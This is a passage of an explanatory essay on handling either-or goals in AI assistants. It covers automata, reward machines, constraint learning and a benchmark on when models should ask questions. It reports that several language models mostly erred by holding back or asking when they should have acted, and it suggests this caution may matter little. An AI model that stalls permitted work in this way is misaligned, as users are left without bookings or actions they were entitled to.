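The English sentence "always book the train or the plane" could mean two things. The first requires every ticket to be for the train or the plane, which permits all 1,048,576 sequences of purchases. The second requires all the tickets to be for the train or all of them to be for the plane, which permits only two sequences.

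The position of "or" matters for probabilities too. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows how to use linear programs to check whether any policy meets a combination of probability targets joined by "and" and "or". The couple could ask for a 95 percent chance of travelling together, whether by train or by plane. They could instead ask that either travelling together by train or travelling together by plane have a 95 percent chance by itself. A single coin toss for both tickets meets the first target but not the second, since it gives each way of travelling together a probability of one half. The second target would suit a couple who need to tell a friend in advance where to collect them.

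A program can follow a formula by translating it into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. For the twenty friends, the states could be "start", "train", "plane" and "failed". The first ticket takes the automaton from "start" to "train" or "plane". Buying a plane ticket in the "train" state leads to "failed", which the automaton cannot leave. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) uses automata to list the ways an agent could succeed, along with what it must avoid. The agent then picks one of these ways as its next subgoal.

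Some tasks have no fixed end. Suppose the couple want to eventually settle on one way of commuting and keep to it, written (F G train) or (F G plane). Programs often handle such tasks with limit-deterministic Büchi automata. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) explains that these automata can make at most one special jump, into a set of states they never leave. For the couple, the jump would mean committing to the train or the plane for good.

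*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2024) describes the jump as a guess, and the automaton rejects the run if the guess is wrong. If the couple commit to the train a week before a strike, the run fails, even though they could have committed to it after the strike. On a task of the form F G a, *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) found that one learning method worked particularly well but couldn't recover when it jumped at the wrong time. Committing prevents an agent from correcting a bad choice as well as from switching halfway.

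### Machines that remember the branch

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that delivers coffee in *Reward Machines*. Collecting the coffee gives no reward, but it moves the machine to a second state, in which reaching the office gives a reward of 1. If the agent steps on a decoration, the task ends without a reward.

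For the couple, the machine could look like this:

| Machine's state | Ticket bought | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | train | Train | 0 |
| Start | plane | Plane | 0 |
| Train | train | Done | 1 |
| Train | plane | Done | 0 |
| Plane | plane | Done | 1 |
| Plane | train | Done | 0 |

This is the memory of the first ticket from the earlier section on rewards, in a form people can read. The assistant can still switch halfway, but it earns nothing if it does. If it can see that only one train seat is left, it has a reason to start with the plane. If the tickets are refundable, the designer can add a row that leads from "Train" back to "Start".

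Removing the plane branch would save only one state here, so there is little reason to do it. Removing branches makes more sense when an assistant has many choices to remember. If the assistant buys a first ticket for each of twenty couples before buying any second tickets, a single machine needs over a million states to record which kind it bought for each couple. The designer could instead use twenty small machines, or remove the plane branch for most of the couples and send them by train.

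One branch can be better than another. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine records which metal the agent collected and later gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. But a reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. It could check that the couple buy exactly two tickets, but not that they take the train and the plane equally often over an unlimited number of trips. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to handle counting.

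Language models can now write these machines from plain instructions. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports that people can easily read and change the results, which would help them notice an "or" in the wrong place. The machine also needs input about what has happened. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a second model to look at images and report events to the machine, and a wrong report can send it to the wrong state.

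The solution is to track the probability of each state. Suppose the second model identifies tickets correctly 90 percent of the time, and the first ticket was equally likely to be of either kind. If the model classifies the first ticket as a train ticket, the probability that the machine should be in the "Train" state is 0.9, so a second train ticket has an expected reward of 0.9 rather than 1. In three sets of simulated tasks, the method succeeded more often than earlier methods that used vision-language models to provide rewards.

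### Learning the pieces from examples

Sometimes people can recognise acceptable outcomes but can't describe them all. A single convex hull around examples of acceptable outcomes, like the one Lindner and colleagues use, can include the unacceptable outcomes between them, as it did when some drivers passed the lorry on the left and others on the right.

Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, recommend sorting the examples into clusters and drawing a hull around each. They use switches, like the one for the couple's tickets, to make sure a solution is a weighted average of examples from only one cluster. The drivers' positions would form one cluster to the left of the lorry and another to the right, with the lorry in neither hull.

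Using more clusters makes the hulls follow the shore more closely. Suppose the campers' round lake has a radius of 100 metres, and the examples cover the whole shore. A single hull includes all the water. If we divide the shore into four equal arcs, each arc's hull reaches 29 metres into the lake, while with twelve arcs it reaches only 3.4 metres. But each extra cluster leaves fewer examples per hull, and with one example per cluster, a program could only copy what it had seen.

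Empty space between clusters doesn't prove that there is a gap in the set of acceptable outcomes, either. Lindner and colleagues trained an agent on left and right turns, and it could also drive straight on. Separate hulls for the two turns could have ruled that out.

Maragno and colleagues tested their approach on food aid, using a program to find the cheapest basket of food that was nutritious and that a model predicted people would find palatable. They trained the model on simulated ratings, so they could check its predictions. One kind of model had a mean squared error of 0.006 on ordinary test baskets but 0.250 on the baskets the program chose. Keeping the program inside a hull of the training examples reduced the second error to 0.017. With fifty clusters, the program ran 89 percent faster than with a single hull, and its baskets cost less than 0.25 percent more on average. Excluding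 blends between clusters therefore raised the price very little, although nobody had designed the task to contain a gap.

The error rose so much because an optimiser looks for extreme solutions. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* that this search exploits small errors in a learned constraint. Suppose a model judges 1,000 plans and wrongly accepts ten. A plan picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being one of the ten. But if those ten are the cheapest because they leave out something important, a program that looks for the cheapest plan will pick one of them every time. A flexible classifier can exclude a gap that a single hull would include, but its main risk is that it may also accept untested regions, and the optimiser will search them.

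Ovalle and colleagues use some of the examples to measure how far off the model's predictions are, and accept a plan only if the whole range of likely results is acceptable. Suppose a reader accepts replies of at most 35 words or at least 65. If a program can predict a reply's length only to within eight words, it should aim for at most 27 words or at least 73. This margin widens the gap between the two target ranges, so the program gives up some good replies to avoid bad ones.

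In a test on designing a chemical reactor, this method met its target of 90 percent acceptable designs with every type of model tested. The standard approach, which relies on a single model, never met it. The method's objective was about 7 percent worse on average than with rival methods that combine many models. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee relies on an assumption that could fail if the optimiser tends to choose designs in regions where the error estimates are unreliable. If the model is poor, the ranges can become so wide that no plan passes.

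Another option is to learn the constraints locally during the search. Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, fit a simple model to examples near the current plan, move to the best point inside the hull of those examples, and repeat. They recommend this for clustered data, where a single model of all the data may be inaccurate. If the acceptable set has separate pieces, the search will probably stay in the piece where it starts and may miss a better one. It can also end up slightly outside the acceptable set. In their illustration, the first three steps exceeded the true limit by 0.141, 0.032 and 0.020.

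Recent evidence that programs can learn non-convex sets mostly concerns sets that are in one piece, rather than split into separate parts. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026), a program learned a peanut-shaped forbidden region that approximates two round obstacles. The safe area around that region isn't convex, but it is in one piece, because a car can drive all the way around.

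A driver may need to learn only one side. Every position at least half a metre to the left of the lorry is acceptable, so a hull around the positions of drivers who passed on the left contains no collisions. The car loses the option of passing on the right, which matters only if something blocks the left.

A learner can also request the examples it lacks. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner chooses start and end points near a suspected obstacle, so that the demonstrator's path is likely to show where the obstacle's edge is. To look for a gap between two good outcomes, a learner could request a blend of them, as a questionnaire would.

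### Asking which branch to take

Asking the user can reduce a large union to a single piece. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty answers can identify one of 1,048,576 combinations. But the assistant doesn't need to ask just because a goal is either-or. If the couple are equally happy with the train and the plane, it can book whichever is cheaper.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a rule in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* for when an assistant should ask the user a question. The assistant lists the acceptable actions for every preference the user might have. If some action is on every list, the assistant takes it. If no list is empty but no action is on all of them, it asks. If the request is impossible, the assistant proposes the smallest permitted change that would make it possible.

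Suppose an assistant books for a stranger who might accept only the train or might accept only the plane. No booking is acceptable under both possibilities, so the assistant should ask. For the couple, it should book without asking. If neither the train nor the plane has two seats left, it might suggest travelling a day later. It should not hedge in any of these cases by buying one ticket of each kind.

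Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 artificial tasks that involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments or matching people. The tasks came in pairs with the same kind of uncertainty, but only one task in each pair required the model to ask a question or propose a change. In one pair, four residents had ranked four apartments, and the model had to choose the apartment whose worst ranking from any resident was best. One comparison was missing from each version. In the first version, the same apartment won however that comparison turned out, so the model should choose it without asking. In the second, the winner depended on the missing comparison, so the model should ask about it.

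| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84% | 70% |

Holding back when they should have acted accounted for 303 of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude's 551. Gemini held back on 11 percent of the tasks where it should have acted, and acted on 6 percent of those where it should have asked or proposed a change.

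The models were more accurate with clearer instructions. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues also spelled out what an answer should contain and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Astra's accuracy rose from 93 to 98 percent, Claude's from 86 to 94 and Gemini's from 92 to 97. Listing the best action for each possible preference is most of what the rule requires, so developers could build that step into an assistant.

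These tasks state the possible preferences and the decision rule exactly, which real customers rarely do. The scoring also penalizes a needless question as much as a missed one. When a ticket can't be refunded, asking a needless question usually does less harm than missing a necessary one, so the models' caution may be less of a problem than the error counts suggest.

Once a user has chosen the train, the assistant can go back to a simple convex goal of two train tickets. This goal excludes the plane as a fallback, but the assistant can restore that option with a second question, "If the train is full, may I book two seats on the plane?"
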